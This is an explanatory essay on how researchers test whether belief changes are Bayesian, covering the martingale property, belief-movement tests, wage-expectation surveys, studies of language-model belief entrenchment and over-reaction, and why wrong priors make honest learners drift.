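# Subjective and true expectations in testing whether belief changes are Bayesian

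## What a Bayesian expects of her own beliefs, and what an observer should expect

Bayesian updating is a rule, based on Bayes' theorem of conditional probability, for using new evidence to revise the probability a person gives to a claim. It is the standard model of learning in economics. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, calls it the dominant paradigm for decisions under uncertainty but says it is less clear how well it describes what people do.

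Researchers testing whether people change their beliefs as Bayesians can ask for probabilities before and after some piece of news, but they seldom know what the news should have meant to each person. According to a theorem about Bayesian beliefs, someone who follows the rule cannot expect her own belief to move in a particular direction. If she thinks tomorrow's evidence will on the whole make her more confident, she should be more confident today. Her expectation is an average over the evidence she might see, weighted by her own probabilities. When researchers average a group's probabilities before and after the news, the result depends on what really happened, so a change in that average does not necessarily mean that the group has broken the rule.

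### Priors, signals and likelihoods

Suppose a claim, such as that a drug works, is either true or false. A believer's prior is the probability she gives the claim before she sees a piece of evidence, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. A signal is a piece of evidence whose chance of appearing depends on whether the claim is true. In an example from Liang's (2022) lecture notes, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, the signal is whether one patient recovers, which happens with probability 3/4 if the drug works and 1/4 if it does not. The likelihoods are the probabilities of each signal if the claim is true and if it is false. A believer's likelihoods are correct when they match the real ones. Someone who thinks that a drug that works cures nine patients in ten, when it cures three in four, has incorrect likelihoods even if she does the arithmetic correctly.

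Bayes' rule combines these ingredients:

posterior = (prior × chance of the signal if the claim is true) ÷ (overall chance of the signal)

The denominator is the overall chance of the signal, whether the claim is true or false. It equals the prior times the chance of the signal if the claim is true, plus (one minus the prior) times the chance of the signal if the claim is false.

The prior matters more than newcomers tend to expect. Liang describes a condition that 1% of people have, and a test that is positive for 95% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone who tests positive has the condition is 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.0495), or about 0.16. It is this low because there are so many more healthy people that false positives outnumber true ones. Psychologists call the mistake of ignoring the prior "base-rate neglect".

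A prior and a set of likelihoods together determine a probability for every combination of truth and evidence, such as the drug being good and the patient recovering. These joint probabilities are the believer's subjective distribution. The true distribution consists of the actual probabilities of these combinations in the setting under study. The two can differ greatly even if the believer applies Bayes' rule perfectly, because the rule governs how she updates her prior, not whether her prior and likelihoods are accurate.

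An expectation is an average of possible values weighted by their probabilities, so "the expected posterior" is incomplete unless we specify whose probabilities we are using.

### Why she cannot expect to change her mind

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a simple example. Somebody watches two tosses of a fair coin and wonders whether both will land heads. Her belief that they will starts at 25%. The first toss moves it to either 50% or zero, with equal chances, so on average it is still 25%.

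The general proof is hardly longer. Let C be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, let S be the signal, and let E be an average that uses the believer's subjective distribution. Her prior is then E[C], and her posterior is E[C | S], the average of C among the cases where that signal appears. So:

E[posterior] = E[ E[C | S] ]

E[ E[C | S] ] = E[C] = prior

The first line is the definition of a posterior. The second is the law of iterated expectations. For example, the average height in a school equals the average of the class averages, weighted by class size. Here the signals correspond to classes, and the outer E must weight each signal by the probability that the believer herself gives it. If it uses someone else's probabilities, the second line no longer follows.

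Economists and statisticians call this result the martingale property. A martingale is a random process whose expected next value is its present value. The property holds at every stage of an inquiry. *Posterior Probabilities* (2022) notes that, whatever has come before, a further observation may raise or lower the posterior but on average leaves it unchanged. This average weights each possible observation by its marginal probability, meaning its probability for someone who does not yet know the truth.

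A Bayesian may still be quite sure that her belief is about to move a long way, as the coin-watcher is. She may even think it is more likely to fall than to rise.

### One signal, averaged three ways

Suppose a believer gives a claim a prior probability of 0.3 and is about to receive a signal about it. A favourable signal has probability 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. She knows these probabilities, so her likelihoods are correct.

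She expects the favourable signal with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If it appears, her posterior is 0.21 ÷ 0.42 = 0.5. The source is right 70% of the time, but it brings her only to even odds because her prior was 0.3. She expects the unfavourable signal with probability 0.58, and it lowers her belief to 0.09 ÷ 0.58, or about 0.155. Her posterior must be one of these two values, and the rows of the table differ in how often each occurs.

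| Whose weights | Favourable signal (posterior 0.5) | Unfavourable signal (posterior 0.155) | Average posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| The believer's own | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.300 |
| The real ones, if the claim is true | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.397 |
| The real ones, if the claim is false | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.259 |

The top row shows the martingale property. She thinks her belief has a 58% chance of falling by 0.145 and a 42% chance of rising by 0.2, so her expected change is zero.

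In the lower rows they do not cancel. If the claim is true, favourable signals turn up more often than she expected, and her average posterior is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.155 = 0.397. If it is false, they turn up less often, and the average is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.155 = 0.259. She has made no mistake in either case. Somebody who knew whether the claim was true would expect her to move slightly towards the truth. The separation of the evidence is the expected posterior if the claim is true minus the expected posterior if it is false, which here is 0.138. Separation is 0 for useless evidence and 1 for conclusive evidence, so a single signal of 70% accuracy is fairly weak evidence here.

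Why does she not expect this movement herself? Because she does not know which of the lower rows she is in. She gives the "true" row a probability of 0.3 and the "false" row 0.7, and

0.3 × 0.397 + 0.7 × 0.259 = 0.119 + 0.181 = 0.3.

Her expected posterior equals her prior. This is consistent with the evidence tending to move her towards the truth. Her expectation averages the upward shift she expects if the hypothesis is true and the downward shift she expects if it is false, weighted by her prior probabilities.

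### The same believer seen from outside

An observer may weight the two averages differently. If he agrees with the believer about the quality of the signal but gives the claim a probability of 0.6, he expects her average posterior to be 0.6 × 0.397 + 0.4 × 0.259, which is about 0.341. So before any evidence arrives, he can predict that her belief will rise on average.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) prove the general version of this in *Information Validates the Prior*. When two Bayesians start from different priors, each expects information to bring the other closer to his or her own view. The observer would expect the believer to stay at 0.3 if the evidence were useless and to reach his own 0.6, on average, if it were conclusive. Between these extremes, he expects better evidence to move her further. Each expects their own belief to stay the same on average, but the believer, reasoning just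 as correctly from her 0.3, expects the observer to come down from 0.6 to about 0.554.

A researcher with data does not need an opinion about the claim, because the counts supply the weights. What the researcher can report is the drift: the observed average posterior minus the average prior. Apart from sampling luck, its size depends on the true distribution. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) contains a short calculation that shows how. It concerns an agent who takes her signals to come from a mixture of two sources when all of them come from one, and for two possible signals its result amounts to this:

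drift = (real frequency of the favourable signal − the frequency she expected) × (posterior after a favourable signal − posterior after an unfavourable one)

For the believer above, the second bracket is 0.345 and the frequency she expected is 0.42. If the claim is true, the real frequency is 0.7, which is 0.28 higher than she expected, so the drift is 0.28 × 0.345, or 0.097, as in the table.

Some studies will therefore find drift even among perfect Bayesians. Suppose a thousand people each assign a claim a probability of 0.3, and each receives an independent signal about it. Their average posterior will be near 0.397 if the claim is true and near 0.259 if it is false, so it will move away from 0.3 either way. Molavi analyses a similar situation, in which the state of the world is fixed and many people draw separate signals.

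Drift is more likely to be zero in studies that cover many claims. Suppose each of the thousand people now considers a different claim, still with a prior of 0.3. If 300 of the claims are true, the priors are calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match frequencies, so 30% of the claims given a 30% probability are true. About 420 favourable signals will appear, as everybody expected, and the drift is zero.

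But suppose 600 of the claims are true. The signals are as accurate as before, and 540 of them are favourable (420 about true claims and 120 about false ones). The average posterior rises to 0.341, a drift of 0.041, because these people started out too pessimistic and the signals move their beliefs closer to the truth on average.

The same drift of 0.041 arises with the original 300 true claims if the source is slanted and nobody in the group knows it. An honest source would give favourable signals about 210 of the 700 false claims, but this one gives them about 330. Adding the 210 favourable signals about true claims makes 540 again. The researcher can't tell the two cases apart, since in both 540 people finish at 0.5 and 460 at 0.155. Both groups applied Bayes' rule without error, but the first learned something while the second was misled by its source.

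Both groups are misspecified, in the sense that their subjective distributions give signals the wrong probabilities. *Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) applies the term to people who use Bayes' rule on a model of their signals that may be wrong. The pessimists are misspecified even though they had the likelihoods right, because a bad prior is enough to make them underestimate how common the favourable signal is.

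Bad updating alone can produce a similar drift. With 300 true claims and an honest source, if people overreact to good news and move to 0.6 after a favourable signal when Bayes' rule gives 0.5, the drift is 0.042.

Augenblick and Rabin represent the view that a four-point drift in average belief is evidence against Bayesian updating. They build statistical tests on the martingale property, chiefly for people whose priors match the objective probability of the claim. For these people, the average posterior should equal the prior, a condition known as Bayes plausibility. *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* (Francetich and Kreps, 2014) instead takes the average using the signal probabilities that hold when the claim is true. Under those probabilities, an observer should expect a Bayesian's belief in the claim to drift upward on average. Molavi argues that drift alone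 cannot rule out Bayesian updating, because for any claim with a prior strictly between 0 and 1, some subjective distribution will account for whatever posteriors the researcher finds.

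## The view that average drift is evidence against Bayesian updating

An observer judging how someone changes her mind seldom knows what she ought to believe. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a woman who gives the Republicans a 35% chance of winning the next presidential election. Two revelations raise her estimate to 54% and then 78%, and an economic forecast lowers it to 44%. The observer cannot say whether 78% was too high unless he knows what the second revelation implied about the election, and he may not.

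An observer who doesn't know what any piece of news meant can still look for a pattern in how a forecaster's probabilities change. Suppose that over many elections, her forecasts of about 80% tend to fall to about 70% within a month. She could improve them by subtracting ten points at the start, without learning anything about politics. Forecasts made by applying Bayes' rule with accurate probabilities couldn't be improved this way, so a predictable change suggests that her probabilities were inaccurate or that she didn't follow Bayes' rule.

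This is the best argument for treating drift as evidence. It doesn't identify the mistake, as Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge, but it applies to election forecasts, wage expectations and other beliefs for which nobody can write down the correct posterior.

### Bayes plausibility

The condition behind these tests comes from game theory. In the 1960s Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied repeated games in which one player knows something that the other does not. The informed player's moves act as signals, and they can lead an opponent who understands the strategy to any set of posteriors, provided the average of those posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, equals the prior.

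Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow named this condition Bayes plausibility in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). Their example is a judge who knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone whose probability of guilt is at least 0.5. A prosecutor chooses which investigation to run but must report the result honestly. His best choice is an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. It produces an incriminating result 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of the time, and the judge's posterior is then 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5, just enough to convict. Otherwise her posterior is zero. Her average posterior is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, equal to her prior. The prosecutor cannot get more than 60% convicted, because if more than 60% of the posteriors were 0.5 or higher, the average posterior would exceed 0.3.

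Researchers use the condition in the other direction. They collect people's posteriors and check whether the average equals the prior. If people know how often each signal occurs, this is the only check available, since Bayesian updating then implies nothing further about their beliefs. Molavi proves this in his Theorem 2, and the reason is easy to see for a single claim. Take any set of posteriors and give the believer these likelihoods:

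chance of a signal if the claim is true = its frequency × the posterior after it ÷ prior

chance of a signal if the claim is false = its frequency × (1 − the posterior after it) ÷ (1 − prior)

With these likelihoods, Bayes' rule gives exactly the posteriors that the researcher observed. The likelihoods are valid probabilities only if each set adds up to 1 across the signals. The first set adds up to the average posterior divided by the prior, which is 1 when the average posterior equals the prior. The second set also adds up to 1 in that case.

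Consider again the believer with a prior of 0.3, who sees a favourable signal 42% of the time. Suppose she overreacts to both signals, moving to 0.6 after a favourable one and 0.083 after an unfavourable one, where Bayes' rule gives 0.5 and 0.155. Her average posterior is still 0.42 × 0.6 + 0.58 × 0.083 = 0.3, so she passes the test. She behaves like a Bayesian who thinks the favourable signal has a probability of 0.84 if the claim is true and 0.24 if it is false. If she overreacts only to the favourable signal, as in the earlier example, her average posterior is 0.342, and no likelihoods that fit a frequency of 0.42 can account for it.

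The check therefore detects people whose errors favour one side, but not those who misjudge the strength of evidence evenly in both directions. This assumes that people know how often the signals occur, an assumption that Molavi's main theorem drops.

### Movement and uncertainty reduction

A practical weakness of average drift is that opposite errors cancel. If people at 20% tend to rise to 25% and people at 80% tend to fall to 75%, the group's average doesn't change. Augenblick and Rabin built a statistic that adds such errors together.

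Belief movement is the sum of the squared changes in a person's belief. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is her current belief. It is greatest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero when she is certain either way. Uncertainty reduction is her uncertainty at the start minus her uncertainty at the end, and it can be negative. For a Bayesian, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction.

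The proof takes one step at a time. Suppose her belief goes from p to q. Then:

movement − reduction = (q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)]

= (1 − 2p)(q − p)

The second line comes from multiplying out the first, where the q² terms cancel. When she holds belief p, the factor 1 − 2p is a fixed number. By the martingale property, the change q − p is zero on average, so the product is also zero on average. The same holds at every later step. Adding up the steps gives total movement minus total reduction, because the uncertainty left at the end of one step is the uncertainty at the start of the next. The proof does not depend on what the signals were or how strong they were.

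Suppose our believer with a prior of 0.3 learns the truth. If the claim is true, her belief jumps to 1. Movement is 0.7² = 0.49 and her uncertainty falls from 0.21 to zero, so movement minus uncertainty reduction is +0.28. If the claim is false, movement is 0.3² = 0.09 and the difference is −0.12. Her own expectation of the difference is 0.3 × 0.28 − 0.7 × 0.12 = 0. A positive or negative difference for a single claim is therefore no sign of error, and the test has to average over many claims.

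Because of the factor 1 − 2p, the statistic measures a tendency to return to 50%. The factor is positive when p is below one half and negative when p is above it, so excess movement appears when low beliefs tend to rise and high beliefs tend to fall. At exactly 50% the factor is zero, so an update from there adds nothing to the statistic, even if the update is unreasonable.

In extreme cases, a single person's record is enough to count as evidence against Bayesian updating. Someone who starts at 50% and eventually learns the truth has an expected movement of 0.25. Since movement cannot be negative, there is at most a 5% chance that it exceeds 5, and Augenblick and Rabin lower that threshold to about 2.07. Nine swings between 25% and 75% would exceed the lower threshold. Too little movement is harder to use as evidence against Bayesian updating. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who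 will win unless he commits a gaffe. An observer who starts at 50% grows slightly more confident with each quiet day. If he wins, she has reached 100% in steps so small that their squares add up to almost nothing.

For larger data sets, Augenblick and Rabin test whether average movement minus average reduction in uncertainty differs from zero by more than chance would explain. They also report the ratio of the two, which should be 1 for Bayesians with correct priors. A ratio of 1.2 means beliefs moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justifies.

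### Which mistakes the test catches

To see which errors would show up, Augenblick and Rabin model people who give too much or too little weight to their prior or to the signal. For example, with a prior of 1/5 and a signal that is right four times in five, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 1/2 after a favourable signal and 1/17 after an unfavourable one. A person who overreacts by treating the signal as if she had seen it twice goes to 4/5 or 1/65 instead. Favourable signals arrive 32% of the time, so her average posterior is about 0.27. Her belief drifts upwards, towards 50%, because overreacting adds 30 percentage points after the favourable signal and subtracts only about four after the unfavourable one.

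Base-rate neglect has a similar effect. Someone who gives her prior half its proper weight moves to 2/3 or 1/9, which averages about 0.29. People who underreact to the signal or overweight their prior drift the other way. Augenblick and Rabin prove that with a correct prior other than one half and a single signal of this kind, overreaction and base-rate neglect always produce excess movement, while the opposite errors always produce too little.

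They then ran simulations to compare their test with a simple test of whether the average change in belief is zero. The table gives the share of simulated samples in which each test rejected Bayesian updating. Each sample had 100 people, who saw a long run of signals that were 75% accurate. The tests were set to reject Bayesian updating about 5% of the time when the people were in fact Bayesian.

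| Simulated people | Movement test | Simple drift test |
|---|---|---|
| Underreact to signals | 63% | 8% |
| Overreact to signals | 62% | 3% |
| Neglect the prior slightly | 70% | 3% |
| Overweight the prior | 100% | 10% |
| Update correctly from a prior of 0.6 when 0.5 is right | 6% | 52% |

The last column shows a problem with relying on raw drift. The simple drift test almost never detected bad reasoning, because the simulated people with biases started at 50% and their errors cancelled. It instead detected a wrong prior in people who reasoned perfectly. The movement test detected the bad reasoning but not the wrong prior, so the view is much stronger when its supporters use movement and reduction than when they only compare averages.

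The movement test also detects a problem that a calibration check misses. Augenblick and Rabin describe a person who forgets everything except the latest signal. Each of her forecasts can be perfectly calibrated given that signal, but she never accumulates knowledge and her belief keeps moving back and forth.

### Forecasters, baseball and betting odds

Augenblick and Rabin's main data come from a forecasting project that ran from 2011 to 2014. It recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres and alumni associations, and paid them for taking part but not for accuracy. The data contain 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 people gave for 291 geopolitical events. Movement exceeded uncertainty reduction by 20%, a gap more than four standard errors from zero, and 64% of individual forecasters had positive excess movement.

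Most forecasters did not enter a final 0% or 100% once an event had resolved, so Augenblick and Rabin added the true outcome to the end of each record. The ratio is higher without these added outcomes, at 1.32, so adding them did not create the excess.

Bad luck is also an unlikely explanation, because it would not persist in the same people. Forecasters with high excess movement in the first half of a year tended to have it in the second half too, with a correlation of 0.23 overall and 0.71 among people who made more than the average number of forecasts. A habit of overreacting would produce this persistence, though a habit of starting from bad priors might too.

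The second data set tests a computer program from the baseball website FanGraphs. After every play, the program estimates each team's chance of winning from how often teams in a similar situation won over the previous ten years or so. Over 11,753 games, movement was about 7% too small. Augenblick and Rabin suggest several possible reasons, including that baseball may have changed since the games in the program's records, or that the program may use a detail of the game at one moment and ignore it at the next. Such a method can be well calibrated and still not be Bayesian.

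The third comes from Betfair, a British betting exchange. They treated the odds during more than 286,000 sporting contests as one person's beliefs. Movement was 4.6% too high, but only 1.2% after they removed very small trades.

A ratio close to 1 can hide offsetting errors. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) splits betting and stock-option prices by the time left before the outcome. Movement exceeded uncertainty reduction early on, when most news is only weakly informative about the result, and was generally lower than uncertainty reduction, or about equal to it, near the end. The same pattern appeared in an experiment in which 500 people started at 50% and saw signals of 16 different strengths. People read too much into signals with an accuracy below about 64% and too little into stronger ones. The movement test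 could not have detected these errors, because everyone started at 50%. The researchers could measure them only because they had designed the signals and knew the correct posteriors.

### Wage expectations

The largest reported violation concerns what people expect to earn. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) used the Survey of Consumer Expectations, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York runs on a representative sample of Americans. Every four months, respondents answer questions about the best job offer they might receive in the next four months, including how likely its wage is to fall in each of several ranges. The sample included 2,459 people, who each responded two or three times between 2015 and 2019.

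They needed the whole range of wages each person thought likely, because the significance of a change in someone's expected wage depends on how uncertain she was beforehand. A $20,000 change is surprising if she was sure of her market value, but not if she had no idea. For a quantity such as a wage, Bayesian updating requires the expected squared change in her estimate to equal the expected fall in the variance of her beliefs about it.

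Average movement in people's expectations was 518% of average uncertainty reduction, about five times as much as their growing certainty could justify. Brown and Chan also report that people revised their beliefs more when offers were better than expected. Their simulations suggest that errors in measuring beliefs are unlikely to explain the whole result.

Brown and Chan report that Conlon, Pilossoph, Wiswall and Zafar separately analyzed the same survey and also found that people changed their beliefs too much. Conlon and coauthors assumed that beliefs and offers were normally distributed and calculated how a Bayesian would update. People raised their expected wages by 47 cents for each extra dollar in an offer, whereas a Bayesian would have raised them by 16 cents. This analysis needed stronger assumptions, but it compared people with a definite benchmark.

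There are two reasons to be careful with the 518%. First, each survey asks about a new four-month period, so the test assumes that the offers a person can expect stay much the same between surveys. Brown and Chan dropped people who had moved to another state for this reason, but promotions and changes in the local job market could also change those offers. Second, most of the sample had jobs and were not looking for new ones. They had little reason to think about the offers they were describing, so their answers may vary arbitrarily between surveys.

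### Regressing changes on priors

Another way to look for predictable changes is to ask whether they depend on the prior. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, did this with large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They took a model's belief at the beginning and end of a stretch of reasoning and fitted a straight line:

change in belief = slope × prior + constant

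The slope is the Martingale Score. It should be zero if the prior doesn't predict changes in belief. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, the average change in a belief that starts at 80% will be six points higher than in one that starts at 20%. A negative slope means that beliefs tend to move towards the middle. A change shared by all beliefs affects only the constant, so if every belief rose by five points, the score would still be zero.

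He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two versions of Llama 4. The models answered forecasting questions, assessed contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and judged whether a conference should accept a scientific paper, given its abstract and reviews. They either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves.

With step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the Reddit questions. These figures are for one step of reasoning, so the effect may build up over a long answer. Telling the models to think critically barely lowered the average slope, from 0.075 with no special instructions to 0.072. In the forecasting debates, none of the slopes differed significantly from zero.

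For the forecasting questions, He and colleagues could compare their measure with accuracy. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, on which a constant forecast of 50% gets 0.25. Setups with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores. On the fitted line for step-by-step forecasting, a slope of zero corresponded to a score slightly better than 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 to a score worse than 0.25. This is useful support for the measure because it links predictable changes to bad forecasts. But it is a correlation across setups, and something else about a setup could cause both. He and colleagues at one point extend the link to paper reviews, but they concede in their limitations that the study does not demonstrate it there.

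The probabilities came from a second model, usually GPT-4o, rather than from the models doing the reasoning. This second model read the reasoning and filled in a probability after each step, and was told to give its own assessment as an independent observer. Strictly speaking, then, the slope describes how a reader's belief changes over the course of the argument. Other judges, including two people, gave broadly similar ratings, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88, which makes it less likely that the result is specific to GPT-4o.

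### When noise looks like over-reaction

Any error in measuring beliefs affects both tests. Suppose a woman's belief stays at 60%, but she reports 65% in March and 57% in April. The researcher records a change that never took place, and the fall from 65% looks like a return towards the middle.

Augenblick and Rabin worked out how much measurement error inflates their statistic. If the errors average zero, are unrelated to one another and have variance σ², they add 2σ² of false movement to each step, σ² from each of the two measurements. They also make measured uncertainty slightly too low at both ends of the step, but those errors cancel. In their simulations, moderate noise raised the ratio only slightly. When 95% of reports from someone whose belief was 50% fell within a band ten points wide, the ratio rose from 1 to 1.022, and with a 20-point band it rose to 1.084. To explain the forecasters'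 ratio of 1.2, reports from someone at 50% would need a standard deviation of 13 points, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausible. They add that if people's beliefs really wander at random by that much, researchers should want to detect it.

The effect on the regression can be larger. The same error enters the prior with a plus sign and the change with a minus sign, which creates a negative slope. If a perfect Bayesian's true beliefs have variance V and the errors have variance σ², the measured slope will be about −σ² ÷ (V + σ²). With a standard deviation of 20 points for true beliefs and 10 for the errors, the slope is −0.01 ÷ 0.05 = −0.2. A perfect Bayesian would then show a steeper slope than almost any He and colleagues found.

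Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) derived that formula and a correction for it in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. Instead of using the prior directly in the regression, they used the belief from one step earlier, whose measurement error is not shared with the change under study. Noise makes each recorded change tend to reverse the one before, so for the movement test they estimated the noise from this tendency and subtracted it.

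They checked both corrections on a simulated agent that was Bayesian by construction. With noise added to the agent's beliefs, the uncorrected slope was −0.035 and the excess movement was 0.024, both clearly different from zero. A researcher would have concluded that the agent over-reacted. After correction, the slope was 0.002 and the excess movement was −0.001, and neither differed significantly from zero.

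Akke and colleagues then applied the corrected tests to five newer language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had to find the best protein, catalyst or chemical reaction by choosing a few experiments at a time and using the results to choose the next ones. After each round, a judge model used their reasoning to estimate the probability they assigned to each ingredient being in the best combination. Excess movement was positive and the slope negative at every step, whether the models were given the real chemical names or a disguised version of the problem. The models over-reacted to new results, and their beliefs moved about three times as much in the first update as in later ones.

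He and colleagues had found the opposite error, entrenchment. Noise of the kind described above cannot explain their positive slopes, because it pushes slopes down. If anything, it would have hidden some of the entrenchment. The two studies used different models and different tasks. In the earlier study, the models mostly reasoned about information they already had, while in the later one they received new data every round. Akke and colleagues regard the findings as compatible. In their view, models entrench when they have only their own opinions to work with and over-react when they have a few noisy results.

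The correction assumes that measurement errors average zero and do not carry over from one round to the next. The first assumption fails if a judge always overstates a model's confidence, and the second fails if a judge misreads a model in the same way every time.

### What defenders say about correct priors

None of these corrections deals with a believer whose prior is wrong. Augenblick and Rabin openly assume correct priors. They treat a sensible prior as part of having rational beliefs, so when they ask whether the woman following the election is rational, they include whether she has "a good model of how elections are won, based on reasonable priors".

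Augenblick and Rabin also think that their test tolerates wrong priors. In the simulations it rejected people with a prior of 0.6 only 6% of the time, and they suggest that this may be an advantage for researchers who care more about flawed reasoning than about bad priors. But that prior was close to both the correct one and 50%, where the statistic is least sensitive. If people with a prior of 0.6 simply learned the truth about claims of which half were true, average excess movement would be 0.02, or 8% of their initial uncertainty. For people with a prior of 0.3 about claims of which 60% were true, it would be 0.12, or 57%, even though they too had only believed what they were shown. Augenblick and Rabin note that excess movement can be positive or negative, because a Bayesian with a wrong prior moves on average towards the right one, and this may take her closer to 50% or further from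 it.

Akke and colleagues defend their use of the tests differently, saying that the tests compare an agent's beliefs with its own earlier beliefs, so nobody has to know the best strategy for the task. They are right that nobody has to know the strategy. But the averages still come from actual experimental results, and a model with overconfident beliefs about chemistry would have to revise them sharply in the first round even if it updated perfectly.

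Brown and Chan acknowledge in a footnote that incorrect priors can make the martingale property fail even when people are Bayesian. They present this as a strength of the test, because it lets researchers detect wrong priors as well as other mistakes. But they also conclude that people are not Bayesian and may need help from policy to learn what they could earn. That conclusion depends on which mistake people are making. Somebody who starts with a poor idea of wages will usually correct it as offers come in, while somebody who keeps forgetting earlier offers may never learn.

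## The view that average drift is what honest learning looks like from outside

If an economist surveys job-seekers who underestimate what they could earn, she will find that their expectations drift upwards as offers come in. A test that assumes no average drift will count this as evidence that they are not Bayesian. According to a second view of average drift, the economist should have expected it, because people who interpret good evidence correctly move towards the truth on average. Several theorems describe how far they move and under what conditions.

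### The loaded die

Francetich and Kreps introduce the idea with a woman who assigns a probability of 0.1 to a die being loaded. If it is loaded, she believes it shows a five with probability 1/5 and each other number with probability 4/25. If she throws a five, Bayes' rule raises her belief that the die is loaded to 2/17, or about 0.118. Any other number lowers it to 8/83, or about 0.096.

Suppose the die really is loaded. Four throws in five will still show something other than a five, so a single throw will probably mislead her. But a five raises her belief by much more than another number lowers it, and her expected posterior is

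1/5 × 2/17 + 4/5 × 8/83 = 0.10064

This is slightly above her prior. Francetich and Kreps prove that, for any number of hypotheses and any kind of signal, the average posterior on a true hypothesis is never below its prior when signals are weighted by their probabilities under that hypothesis. The two are equal only if the signal is useless, meaning every result is as likely under the true hypothesis as it is overall.

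The shortest proof rearranges Bayes' rule:

chance of a signal if the claim is true = overall chance of the signal × posterior ÷ prior

The overall chance is the one the believer herself expects. So if the claim is true, a signal that would double her belief turns up twice as often as she expects, and one that would halve it turns up half as often. Multiplying each posterior by its chance if the claim is true, and adding up, gives

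expected posterior if the claim is true = E[posterior²] ÷ prior

where E again uses her subjective distribution. The average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance, and the martingale property makes her average posterior equal to her prior. Therefore

expected posterior if the claim is true = prior + (variance of the posterior ÷ prior)

A variance cannot be negative, which proves the theorem.

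The statistician I. J. Good published an earlier, related theorem in 1965 and credited it to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on wartime codebreaking. It concerns the factor by which a signal multiplies the odds on a hypothesis. The logarithm of the factor in favour of the true hypothesis is positive on average. If the die is loaded, a five multiplies the odds that it is loaded by 1.2 and any other number multiplies them by 0.96, so the average logarithm is 1/5 × 0.1823 − 4/5 × 0.0408, or about 0.0038 per throw. The woman started at odds of one to nine, so she needs about 577 throws before her expected log-odds reach even odds. Drift from weak evidence can therefore be far too small for a survey to detect.

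Francetich and Kreps asked many colleagues in economics and statistics whether they knew the theorem about posteriors. None did, though none found it surprising, and the more ardent Bayesians complained that it was an unnatural thing to say. The complaint is partly fair, because a believer who doesn't know the truth cannot use the theorem to form her beliefs. But the theorem's average is the natural one for a researcher who compares beliefs with known outcomes.

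Sergiu Hart and Yosef Rinott later proved a stronger version in *Posterior Probabilities*, using the rearranged rule above. If the claim is true, the believer's chance of ending up above any given level of confidence is at least as high as she thinks. This still holds if the researcher looks only at posteriors within some range, such as those above one half. Hart and Rinott give the example of a trader who knows an asset is good while the rest of the market is unsure. He can expect the next company report to raise the price, so he buys before it comes out.

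The theorem applies again after each piece of evidence, so even if the first few throws have misled the woman, her next posterior is still expected to be at least as high as her current one. Her posterior is also unlikely to fall far below her prior. Francetich and Kreps show that, when a claim is true, the chance that the posterior is below some level at a given time is at most ln(prior) ÷ ln(level), which is one third for a prior of 0.1 and a level of 0.001. The rearranged rule gives a tighter limit, because it implies that the expected value of 1 ÷ posterior is at most 1 ÷ prior. The chance of falling below the level is therefore at most level ÷ prior, which is 1% in this example.

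### How far the average moves

For a yes-or-no claim, these results lead to an exact formula for drift. Suppose a group of people each consider a different claim. They all start with a prior of p, but a share q of the claims are true. They see evidence of the same quality and know its likelihoods. Let T be the expected posterior if a claim is true and F the expected posterior if it is false. The average posterior is then qT + (1 − q)F. By the martingale property, p = pT + (1 − p)F. Subtracting the second from the first gives

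drift = (q − p) × (T − F)

The last bracket is the separation of the evidence, which was 0.138 for the believer with a prior of 0.3 and a signal of 70% accuracy. If 60% of the claims are true, the drift is (0.6 − 0.3) × 0.138 = 0.041, which matches the count of a thousand people. The formula also applies to a group judging a single claim, where q is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

Separation has a simple meaning of its own. If the claim is true, the expected posterior is above the prior by V ÷ p, where V is the variance of the posterior under the subjective distribution. If the claim is false, the expected posterior must be below the prior by V ÷ (1 − p), because otherwise the two would not average to p. Adding these distances gives

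separation = V ÷ p + V ÷ (1 − p) = V ÷ [p(1 − p)]

For the same believer, V = 0.42 × 0.2² + 0.58 × 0.145² = 0.029. Dividing by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 gives 0.138 again. Augenblick and Rabin call the denominator her uncertainty, and V is how much she expects the evidence to reduce it. Separation is therefore the share of her uncertainty that she expects the evidence to remove, here about 14%.

A quantity between 0 and 1 with mean p has variance at most p(1 − p), so separation cannot exceed 1. Honest drift therefore points towards the true rate and never passes it. The next table shows this for the group with a prior of 0.3 and a true rate of 0.6, using signals that are independent given whether the claim is true.

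| Signals of 70% accuracy | Separation | Drift | Average posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.341 |
| 2 | 0.251 | 0.075 | 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.490 | 0.147 | 0.447 |
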